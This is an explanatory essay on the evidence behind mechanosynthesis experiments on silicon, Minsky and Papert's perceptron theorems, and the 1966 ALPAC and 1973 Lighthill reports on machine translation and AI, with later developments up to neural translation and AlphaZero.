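A tunnelling microscope does not show which element each atom is, so the team had to infer what it had made. Images of the tool were one source of evidence, because they change in a characteristic way when the tool loses its iodine, picks up hydrogen or gives up its carbon. Barrera and colleagues checked the change for iodine loss with ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon–iodine bonds. The light made the tool look taller and blurrier, as the voltage had.

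The new feature on the silicon also matched a simulated image of a carbon pair spanning the trough, and did not match known defects or other ways the pair might bond. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, then made carbon pairs another way, by using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules on bare silicon, and found the same arrangement. The second experiment came from the same company, but its method could go wrong in different ways, so it is a useful check.

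The evidence for the four-carbon chain is less complete. It has the lowest calculated energy of the arrangements considered, by more than 2 electronvolts, and its image broadly matches the simulated one. But the simulated image has a dark line that the real one lacks, a difference Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. Nobody had reported this structure before, so there was no known example to compare it with.

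### What worked, and how often

In the hydrogen experiments, Barrera and colleagues were more reliable at removing a single atom than at removing the one they had aimed at. They removed a single atom in 27 of 28 trials, but according to the supplementary data, only 20 of those 27 were the intended atom. In the one failed trial, the tool appears to have broken, and the next approach stripped hydrogen from a large area. When they removed a second atom to make a pair of sites, they got a single atom in all 24 trials and the intended one in 21.

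For carbon, Cowie and colleagues counted four successive steps, each starting from a correctly built structure.

| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

They also placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. The pairs stayed intact for days to weeks in the cold microscope.

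On bare silicon the same tool was far less selective. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. To make a tool that only removed silicon, they replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin.

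This is some of the best evidence in the series. The team correctly predicted which way a change in the tool would shift the outcome, and a misread image would not easily produce the predicted shift. But 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%, and "success" means only that the tool took silicon without leaving carbon. Some operations also dislodged a second silicon atom.

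### From four steps to a thousand

A structure needs every step to work, so the yields multiply:

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

About 70% of attempts to build the two four-carbon chains should therefore succeed, not counting failures in preparing the sites. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. For half of such sequences to succeed, the error rate would have to be about 0.07% per step.

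The factories in *Nanosystems* depend on error rates well below one in a billion. Placing the first carbon pair fails about 7% of the time, which is at least 70 million times too often. To show with 95% confidence that a reaction fails less than once in a billion tries, an experimenter would need about three billion successes in a row, whereas the four carbon steps total 351 attempts.

Heat directly caused almost none of the failures. At 4 kelvin, by the same rough formula used for Drexler's error rates, an energy margin of only 0.1 electronvolts would make heat-driven unwanted reactions essentially impossible. In the most common identified failure, which happened in 9 of the 351 attempts, the tool took a neighbouring hydrogen atom. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool may have flexed, that the aim may have been off, or that the hydrogen may have tunnelled across to the carbon. Stiffer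 tools and better positioning might help with the first two, but Drexler's calculated error rates are not much of a guide to failures of this sort.

If error correction could detect and undo every failure, a step with a 93% yield would need only about 1.08 tries on average. CBN can already inspect each product before continuing, and Blue and colleagues demonstrated a simple repair by removing a silicon atom that an earlier operation had left on the surface. But a carbon structure would need its own repair reactions, and the worst failures damage the surrounding site.

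### Which objections survive

Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections no longer work as general arguments. One tool placed a carbon pair in the right position without a separate manipulator for every nearby atom, and it usually released the pair afterward. Smalley had also asked for precise chemistry that worked without water, and these reactions take place in a vacuum.

His better objection, that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, is somewhat weaker now. The list includes removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon from silicon, bonding carbon to silicon and bonding carbon to carbon, but all four use closely related tools and one type of silicon surface. Moriarty's challenge to pull a hydrogen atom off diamond is still unmet, because the company removed hydrogen from silicon instead.

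Crowding may also still cause problems. The step with the lowest yield extends a carbon pair next to a finished chain, and it sometimes produces the same unintended structure. Cowie and colleagues propose that either the tool or the new chain bonds to the neighbouring chain. But that yield comes from only 32 attempts, so chance could partly explain why it is lower.

Removing silicon now works at 77 kelvin, but all the carbon work was done at 4 kelvin, and nobody has shown any of these reactions at room temperature with the new tools. The longest carbon chain has four atoms, far short of a three-dimensional block of diamond.

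The experiments did little to solve the problems of manufacturing. Each tool molecule delivers its carbon once, and nobody has refilled one. The microscope carries out one operation at a time. It can't make another microscope, or even another tool molecule, which chemists make in ordinary glassware.

### A principle or a technology?

Future Timeline (2026) reports that Allis describes the 2026 work as having resolved the feasibility debate, and that he told social media followers he had been working on the theory for more than 22 years. Biostasis, a cryonics organisation, hopes to use such technology to repair frozen patients, but its assessment, *Mechanosynthesis*, is more careful. It concludes that Smalley's two finger problems were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions", but lists refilling tools, working in parallel and independent replication among the remaining tasks.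 In a Hacker News discussion of the carbon paper (2026), one commenter considered the basic question answered and asked where all the necessary manipulators would come from.

None of the scientists who criticised Drexler's proposals in the 2000s appears to have published a response yet. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an earlier sceptical essay, warned that the obstacles to building an assembler might prove "entirely insurmountable in practice", and the CBN results, even if all correct, do not rule that out.

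Allis is right about the principle. If the company's account of its products is correct, a machine can form strong chemical bonds at chosen sites by positioning the reactants. This demonstration came about 25 years after Smalley's 2001 article and covers only a few reactions under stated conditions. The feasibility of molecular manufacturing also depends on having enough different reactions, performing them quickly and cheaply, and keeping errors from accumulating. Measured error rates, which the 2006 review lacked, now exist for a handful of reactions, but they don't show how low the rates can go.

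No other laboratory appears to have repeated the work. Blue and colleagues disclose that all of them are or were affiliated with the company, which has filed patents. The company keeps the underlying data private but will consider reasonable academic requests for it. Another group would need the special molecules, the heated silicon probes and a suitable microscope, so replicating the work would be closer in difficulty to replicating the high-pressure hydride results than to replicating LK-99. The company has published how it makes the probes, and a laboratory that already images silicon at 4 kelvin would have much of the other equipment. The obvious first experiment would be to remove a single hydrogen atom.

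## How did a theorem about simple neural networks become a verdict on all of them?

Smalley never proved that molecular assemblers were impossible, but Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT did prove theorems about neural networks, which are machines made of many simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. The theorems are correct but apply only to networks with one layer of trainable connections. After Minsky and Papert published their book *Perceptrons* in 1969, many people took it to show that all neural networks were a dead end. Few researchers challenged that view until 1986, and doubts about large networks lasted until 2012.

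### Rosenblatt's machine

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron in 1957, and his team at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo then built one, the Mark 1. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how the room-sized machine worked. A "retina" of 400 light sensors fed 512 association units through fixed, randomly placed wires, with up to 40 running to each unit. The association units fed eight response units through connections whose strengths, or weights, could change. Small motors turned the dials that set the weights.

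A response unit adds up the weights of its active inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold θ:

output = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

Here each *x* is 1 if that input is active and 0 if it is not. To train the machine, someone shows it a pattern and compares its output with the correct answer. If the unit does not fire when it should, the weights on its active inputs go up by a fixed amount. If it fires when it should not, they go down by the same amount. If the output is correct, the weights stay the same. Rosenblatt proved in 1960 that if some set of weights solves the task, this rule will find a solution in a finite number of steps. His proof did not cover tasks that no set of weights can solve.

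In July 1958, before the machine was built, the US Office of Naval Research, which was paying for the perceptron project, presented it to the press in Washington. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer, and in 97 of 100 trials it correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". It also reported Rosenblatt's prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly.

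Rosenblatt disliked much of the coverage, but he had contributed to it. That summer, he wrote in his laboratory's magazine that the world would soon have a machine able to recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). However, the learning rule he published two years later needs a trainer who already knows the answers.

The demonstration showed much less than the headlines suggested. A simple perceptron groups pictures by how much they overlap on the retina. It could therefore tell left from right, but not squares from triangles of about the same size that could appear anywhere on the retina. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limit in his technical papers.

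### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the task of firing when exactly one of two inputs is active. Suppose a single response unit receives the two inputs directly. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are active. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it fire for either input alone, as it should, but it still fires for both together. No other choice of numbers helps, because the unit would have to meet four conditions:

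- Neither input active, so it must stay silent: 0 < θ
- First input only, so it must fire: *w*₁ ≥ θ
- Second input only, so it must fire: *w*₂ ≥ θ
- Both inputs active, so it must stay silent: *w*₁ + *w*₂ < θ

The second and third conditions give *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, the sum is greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. If the threshold is 1, for example, each weight must be at least 1, so their sum is at least 2.

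This was already known by 1969, since J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review. It was also not a serious obstacle to Rosenblatt's machine, because an association unit wired to both points can detect when both are active, and a large negative weight on that unit then cancels the unwanted response.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert asked how much of the retina the association units had to connect to. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967), a forerunner of the book, defined the *order* of a task as the smallest number *k* for which a weighted sum of tests, each depending on at most *k* points, can decide the task. Exclusive-or has order 2.

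They then considered parity, the task of deciding whether the number of active points is odd. Only the number of active points matters, so the weights can be averaged over every rearrangement of the points without changing the answers. This turns the weighted sum into a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of active points. For the perceptron to be right every time, the polynomial has to change sign whenever that number goes up by one. With two points it must change sign twice, which a straight line cannot do, and with 400 points it must change sign 400 times, which requires a degree of at least 400.

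At least one association unit must therefore be connected to every point on the retina. Each unit in the Mark 1 was connected to at most 40 of the machine's 400 sensors, so no amount of training could have taught it the parity of the whole retina. Even wiring a unit to every point would not have made the task practical. If each unit fires when all its points are active, the largest weight needed doubles with every point added.

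Connectedness means that all the active points belong to a single figure. Minsky and Papert proved that it has no finite order, so units need more and more connections as the retina grows. Their 1969 book put the requirement at many hundreds of points per unit for a retina of 100 by 100 points with its edges joined.

A simpler version of the argument, for units that each cover only a small patch, works much like the exclusive-or example. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. A small change at either end joins the pieces, but both changes together leave the figure in two pieces. Because no unit covers both ends, the effects of the two changes on the weighted sum add. Each change alone must raise the sum above the threshold, so both together raise it even further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

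An ordinary computer can do both tasks easily by working through the points one at a time. For reasonably regular figures, Minsky and Papert's method for connectedness needs to store only two positions, or about 27 bits on a retina of 100 by 100. This comparison helped symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but not as a tool for engineers who need such tasks done. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the finished design, when its supporters saw it as a first step.

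### The conjecture about many layers

The theorems do not rule out a network with a layer of trainable units, now called hidden units, between its inputs and its output. Two hidden units are enough to compute exclusive-or. In one such network, all the input weights are 1, hidden unit A fires when the sum of the inputs reaches 0.5, and hidden unit B fires when it reaches 1.5. The output unit has a weight of 1 for A, a weight of −1 for B, and a threshold of 0.5.

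| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert had published the general form of this solution themselves. Their 1967 paper gives a two-layer machine that computes parity for any number of points, using about one hidden unit per point. With two points, it reduces to the network above. The machine doesn't contradict their theorem, because every hidden unit is connected to every point.

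They admitted in the same paper that they did not understand such machines very well, but they were "quite certain" that deeper properties such as connectedness would remain out of reach. In the 1969 book they saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to many layers. They invited others to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem for many-layered machines. Although they had clearly labelled this as a judgement, people who cited the book against neural networks in general treated it as another proven result.

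An online account under the name of Minsky goes further, claiming that even a many-layered network cannot recognise connectedness unless it has about as many layers as the retina has points. It calls the exclusive-or result fairly trivial. The account admits that there is no decent proof of the claim about layers, and the claim is false. A network can test whether a path of at most two steps joins each pair of points, then use those answers to test for paths of up to four steps, then eight, and so on. Fourteen doublings cover every path on a retina of 10,000 points, so about 30 layers are enough. This network would be impractical to build, because each doubling would take about a trillion units, but it refutes the claim about layers.

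### Who had already left

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and the dates they gave him don't fit well with the usual story that the book killed the field. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*, a 2022 review, gives a version of that story. It partly attributes the first AI winter, a period in which funding for AI research and confidence in it fell sharply, to the hype of 1958 and the exclusive-or criticism.

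Researchers knew by 1961 that networks with hidden layers could in principle compute any logical function, but they did not know how to train them. When a one-layer network makes a mistake, the learning rule can correct the weights that produced it. Training a network with a hidden layer requires working out which hidden units contributed to the mistake, and nobody had a reliable way to do that. Rosenblatt listed the problem among unsolved questions in 1962.

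Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University adjusted whichever hidden units needed the smallest change. This worked in small experiments, but the group never found a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1966 he had moved on to adaptive antennas, where his one-layer learning rule worked very well.

Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same problem training more than one layer. Rosen recalled that everybody knew this was the critical problem, and that his group never solved it. When its money ran out around 1966, the group switched to symbolic AI and began building a mobile robot, with help from a former student of Minsky's. So two of the three main American groups had given up on neural networks about three years before the book came out.

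Symbolic AI also had more money behind it. Early AI depended heavily on military funding, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed symbolic AI. Denicoff was sure that, well before 1969, Rosenblatt had already failed to attract more money. A colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell remembered larger grants, and blamed their loss on the Mansfield Amendment, which limited Pentagon research in the 1970 budget to work with direct military relevance. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

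Papert, who wrote in *One AI or Many?* that he was not a neutral observer of this history, acknowledged in 1988 that he and Minsky had been driven partly by seeing money go to projects they considered misguided.

The rival explanation is that work on perceptrons had already slowed for lack of new results. Minsky and Papert defended themselves this way in their 1988 edition, as Hardt and Recht (2021) note in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. The departures from Stanford support this explanation. But Minsky had been making his case at conferences since the late 1950s, and Olazaran argues that it had done much of its damage by the mid-1960s. Olazaran also thinks Minsky probably influenced the Stanford Research Institute's change of direction, but his evidence is weak, since the researchers there mostly mentioned money and lack of progress.

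Olazaran calls the book the "last push", which seems about right, because it came too late to start the decline but gave people a reason not to come back. He argued in a later article that the official history, in which neural networks had been shown to be hopeless, helped to legitimise symbolic AI. But he goes too far in treating the whole outcome as a contest of rhetoric. People could dispute only the importance of the theorems, and the failure to train hidden layers was a good reason to work on something else. In McMullin's terms, the limits of one-layer perceptrons were resolved, while work on many-layered ones ended partly by abandonment and partly by closure.

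### Training the hidden layer

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train hidden units with backpropagation. The method generalised a rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published in 1960, which corrected each weight in proportion to the error.

The method needs units that respond smoothly. A unit with a sharp threshold usually doesn't react at all to a small change in a weight, and then suddenly flips, so its output gives no hint of which way to adjust. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises gradually from 0 to 1. Training then repeats four steps:

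1. Feed in a pattern and record the output of every unit.
2. Compare the final output *o* with the correct answer *t*, and calculate an error signal δ = (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*).
3. Pass this signal backwards. A hidden unit with output *h*, connected to the output unit by a weight *v*, receives the signal *v* × δ × *h*(1 − *h*).
4. Change each weight by a small constant times the input it carries times the error signal of the unit it feeds.

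Suppose a smooth version of the exclusive-or network gives too high an output when both inputs are active, so that δ is negative. Unit B has a negative weight to the output, so its own error signal is positive and its input weights rise, which makes it suppress the output more strongly next time. Unit A has a positive weight to the output, so its input weights fall. The method thus determines what each hidden unit should do, which Widrow's group could not do in general.

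Backpropagation is not guaranteed to find a solution even when one exists, because it only follows the local slope of the error and can stop at a poor answer. It therefore did not supply the powerful learning theorem that Minsky and Papert had allowed might be found. People came back to neural networks because they could see backpropagation work on small problems, including exclusive-or and parity.

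Paul Werbos described backpropagation, a method for training multilayer networks, in his 1974 doctoral thesis, five years after *Perceptrons* was published. It attracted little attention at a time when few people were still looking for such a method. This is some evidence that the closure of the debate did harm.

### From small problems to ImageNet

The new results did not show that the method would work on large problems, and Minsky and Papert pressed this point in 1988. In one of the 1986 demonstrations, a network learned to recognise whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical. There are only 64 possible patterns, yet training took 1,425 passes through all of them, or 91,200 presentations.

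Extra layers also made networks harder to train. The factor *h*(1 − *h*) in step 3 is never more than 0.25, so unless large weights compensate, ten layers can shrink the error signal to about a millionth of its original size. The earliest layers then hardly learn. Networks were reading handwritten digits on cheques by the 1990s, but many researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, whose training reliably finds the best solution for the given data.

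The result that changed most minds came from the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Entrants had about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training, and a program could make five guesses for each test picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with eight layers of trainable weights. Its five guesses all missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best team. Some of their training used pictures from outside the contest, but without them the error rate was 16.4%. The previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8%.

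Their network had about 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with 512 in the Mark 1, and it trained for five or six days on two graphics cards. It also used a type of unit that passes the error signal back at full strength whenever it is active, which eased the problem of shrinking signals. The network required faster hardware, far more labelled data and several improvements in technique, but no new theorem. It came 26 years after backpropagation became widely known and 54 years after the press conference in Washington.

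Sceptics had little basis for disputing the result. Every team was scored by the same rule against the same hidden test answers, so people already agreed on what would count as success, as they had with Collins's laser. In the 2013 contest, most entrants used deep neural networks.

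## Why did official reports in 1966 and 1973 end funding for machine translation and AI, and were they right?

Machine translation in the United States and AI research in Britain lost much of their support after official reports, whereas neural networks lost theirs gradually, without an official decision. An American committee wrote the first report in 1966, and a British mathematician wrote the second, published in 1973. Both reports were mostly right about the methods and computers of their day. Neither the committee nor the mathematician claimed to have proved that the subject was impossible, but their reports made further research much harder to fund.

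### Sixty sentences in New York

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian entered more than 60 sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content."

The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, according to Hutchins in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. One rule dealt with word order. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, so the dictionary gave *gyeneral* the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. Whenever the program reached a word coded 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

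The team had picked the sentences in advance, and many were nearly the same. For example, one said that the market determined the price of potatoes, and another said the same about wheat. Even so, Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that automatic translation in important areas of several languages might be a fact in "five, perhaps three, years". He also predicted that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 80 times the vocabulary with only about 17 times the rules, although every new word can bring new meanings and combinations. Plumb (1954) wrote on the front page of the New York Times, in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

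### The box in the pen

In 1951 MIT made the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel the first person with a post for studying machine translation. By the end of the decade he thought the field was pursuing the wrong goal. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives the example of a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it. The example continues, "The box was in the pen."

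In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen", the word "pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and most languages use different words for the two. Readers immediately choose the enclosure because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought a machine could choose the right meaning by looking at enough neighbouring words. Bar-Hillel replied that the surrounding words are enough only for a reader who already knows about boxes and pens.

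His colleagues suggested giving the machine that knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts because they can infer new ones at will. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

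Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could pick the right meaning of "pen". He also made a weaker claim, a forecast that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future. His argument supports the forecast well, but it supports the claim of impossibility only if nobody could ever find a way to give a machine the necessary knowledge. He had shown only that nobody had found one by 1960.

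He also warned against judging progress by the number of ambiguities a program had removed. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three meanings for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 translations remain, so the job looks nearly finished even though the hard words are still unsettled.

Bar-Hillel wanted machines to do part of the translating and human editors the rest, and he wanted basic research to continue. He encouraged colleagues to go on investigating, among other things, "machines that will learn to translate" (Bar-Hillel, 1959). Anthony Oettinger, who had worked on Russian translation at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger, 1963).

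### What the American committee measured

By the mid-1960s, US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, examined what this spending had produced. ALPAC (1966) had better evidence than most official reviews because one committee member, John Carroll, ran an experiment.

Carroll compared three human and three machine translations of sentences from a Russian book. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated each sentence from 1 to 9 for intelligibility, without knowing who or what had translated it. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". The translations ranked in almost the same order when rated for faithfulness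 to the original.

Unedited machine output was cheap, but it also took twice as long to read, so the committee worked out whether it saved money overall:

saving = *C*_H − *C*_M − *W* × *N* × (*T*_M − *T*_H)

Here *C*_H and *C*_M are the costs of human and machine translation per 1,000 Russian words, *W* is the hourly cost of a reader's time, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*_M and *T*_H are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. The committee used $21.60 for a cheap government translation service, $7.63 for the machine, $10 an hour for the reader, and reading times of 0.16 hours for the machine version and 0.08 hours for the human one. The saving from machine translation is then $13.97 − $0.80 × *N*, which is positive only with 17 or fewer readers.

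One agency sent about 90% of its translations to 175 people. If all of them read every word, machine translation would lose about $126 per 1,000 words. Most of them probably did not, so this calculation overstates the loss. Machine translation corrected by people cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, more than the roughly $33 that contractors charged.

The verdict would reverse if machine output were as easy to read as a human translation. The last term in the formula would then disappear, and the machine would save $13.97 per 1,000 words no matter how many people read the translation. Nothing in the committee's data ruled out that much improvement.

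The committee also found no shortage of translators. The government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but acknowledged that nobody could rule out its arriving quickly. It printed a letter from Victor Yngve of MIT, who agreed that unedited output was useless but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

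ALPAC recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, without expecting it to produce practical translation. It also recommended improving human translation, partly with machine aids. A German military agency had already found that its translators took 66% longer on average without a computer-made glossary for the text.

Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. The translation company Pangeanic points out that some accounts exaggerate the 1966 report's impact, since work also continued at Wayne State University.

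### Lighthill's three categories

In Britain, AI researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The Science Research Council, which funded them, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), citing the historian Jon Agar, reports that the council gave him quite a strong steer about what it expected him to find.

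The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and four replies. He divided AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines for particular practical jobs, such as recognising speech or translating.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system:** models of how brains and minds work.
- **B, building robots:** a "bridge" between the other two, which included general research on problem solving, vision and language.

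Lighthill thought that work in A and C had been disappointing but respectable. He thought B was failing, and gave the combinatorial explosion as one general reason for the field's disappointments.

To see what he meant, suppose a program has three choices at every step. Looking four steps ahead means checking 3⁴ = 81 sequences, and looking 20 steps ahead means checking about 3.5 billion. A computer 1,000 times faster can look only about six steps further in the same time, because 3⁶ is 729. Faster hardware alone therefore could not make it practical to check every sequence in a long search.

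Programmers dealt with this by using heuristics, rules of thumb about which choices to ignore. If a heuristic safely discards one of three choices at every step, 20 steps leave 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences. Lighthill accepted that this worked, but said the heuristics came from people who knew the problem. The best chess programs played like good English club players, which he credited mostly to the humans who had supplied their rules for judging a position. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

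### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, said the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for basic research. He agreed that nobody could yet make a program create its own heuristics, but thought it was too early to know how far heuristics could limit the combinatorial explosion. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers, although the US effort was at least 20 times the size of Britain's. He compared research robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight.

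Michie's list of the field's results included alpha–beta pruning, a way of searching games. Once a program finds one reply that makes a move worse than another it has already checked, it can skip the remaining replies to that move without changing the final answer. If it checks the best moves first, it needs to look at only 17 of the 81 positions in the four-step tree, and about 118,000 of the 3.5 billion in the 20-step tree. The search still grows exponentially, but a general method can make it far smaller.

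The computer scientist Roger Needham, on the other hand, basically agreed with Lighthill, and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label".

John McCarthy of Stanford University, a founder of AI, wrote his own reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics could reduce it. He mainly objected that the three categories left out what AI researchers mostly studied, the structure of problem solving itself, whether in people or machines. But he admitted that some of his colleagues had made rash predictions, and that many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how.

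In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution for BBC television. McCarthy later recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it, and being astonished when Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. The BBC cut the exchange, so viewers did not learn how readily Lighthill would abandon a difficult science, even one close to his own. Other researchers kept working on turbulence and made considerable progress.

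Lighthill's report made no costed recommendations, but the funding council and much of Britain's academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next major programme began only after a meeting in September 1982. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, notes that people have often blamed the report for the slowdown.

Both episodes were closures in McMullin's sense, but ALPAC's evidence was much better than Lighthill's. Anyone could repeat Carroll's experiment or put new prices into the formula. Lighthill described his report as a "highly personal view", and it gave readers little they could check.

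### A verdict from the market

In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. Lighthill had praised a similar approach, which relied on detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. Many expert systems ran on specialised computers, whose market collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose machines became good enough. The rules were also expensive to keep up to date. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, part of a later exchange about Lighthill, quotes a Wall Street Journal headline of July 1990 about slow growth and "Big Cutbacks" in the AI industry. Customers had decided that many of these products were not useful enough to justify the price, but some systems worked well and their owners kept them.

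### Translation after 1966

Machine translation was in practical use within about a decade of ALPAC's report. From 1977 a Canadian program called MÉTÉO translated public weather forecasts, which use few words and few sentence patterns. The committee knew that machines could translate simple or selected text very well, but wrongly dismissed this as having no practical significance.

In the late 1980s researchers at IBM stopped writing grammar rules and let a program learn from the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. They eventually used about 1.8 million pairs of sentences. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looked for the English sentence *e* that gave the highest value of

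*P*(*e*) × *P*(*f* | *e*)

The first factor is how likely *e* is as a piece of English, and the second is how likely *f* is as its French translation. Bar-Hillel had not expected much from statistical methods, and his 1960 survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics". In 2006 Google began offering statistical translation free online. It often gave readers the gist, but it made many mistakes of the kind Bar-Hillel had described, because counts of short phrases contain little information about facts such as the size of a toy box.

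Google began switching to neural networks in 2016. A design introduced the next year represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts that list using the other words in the passage. This means "toy" and "box" can shift "pen" towards the meaning "enclosure", because the network has learned from enormous amounts of text in which people put large objects in playpens rather than ballpoints.

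Weaver was therefore right that the surrounding words could settle a word's meaning, though this takes background knowledge, as Bar-Hillel argued. But Bar-Hillel wrongly assumed that somebody would have to supply that knowledge as an encyclopedia, when a machine could pick up much of it from ordinary writing.

Current language models choose the right meaning in Bar-Hillel's passage and in newly written sentences of the same kind. The new sentences are better evidence, because the passage is famous and the models were probably trained on discussions of it. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Another group then found that judges preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences. Newer models can process whole documents, and their translations of ordinary text in widely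 written languages often need no editing. They are less reliable in languages with little written material.

Bar-Hillel's claim about every imaginable program was therefore false, but his forecast held for more than half a century. ALPAC's more cautious conclusion was also right. More money in 1966 would probably not have brought good translation much sooner, since researchers had neither millions of machine-readable translated sentences nor computers that could learn from them. The extra money might have kept more people working on the problem and led them to start collecting such text earlier.

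### Search and learning after 1973

McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would improve quickly. He lost in 1978, when David Levy, an international master, beat the best program of the time. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them largely by criteria that people had designed, which fits Lighthill's account that the intelligence in such programs came from people.

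AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind announced in 2017, is an exception. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess but no examples of human play. It played against itself, and a neural network learned which moves were worth considering and which positions were good. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero still faced the combinatorial explosion, but it had created its own heuristics, the problem Sutherland had called unsolved.

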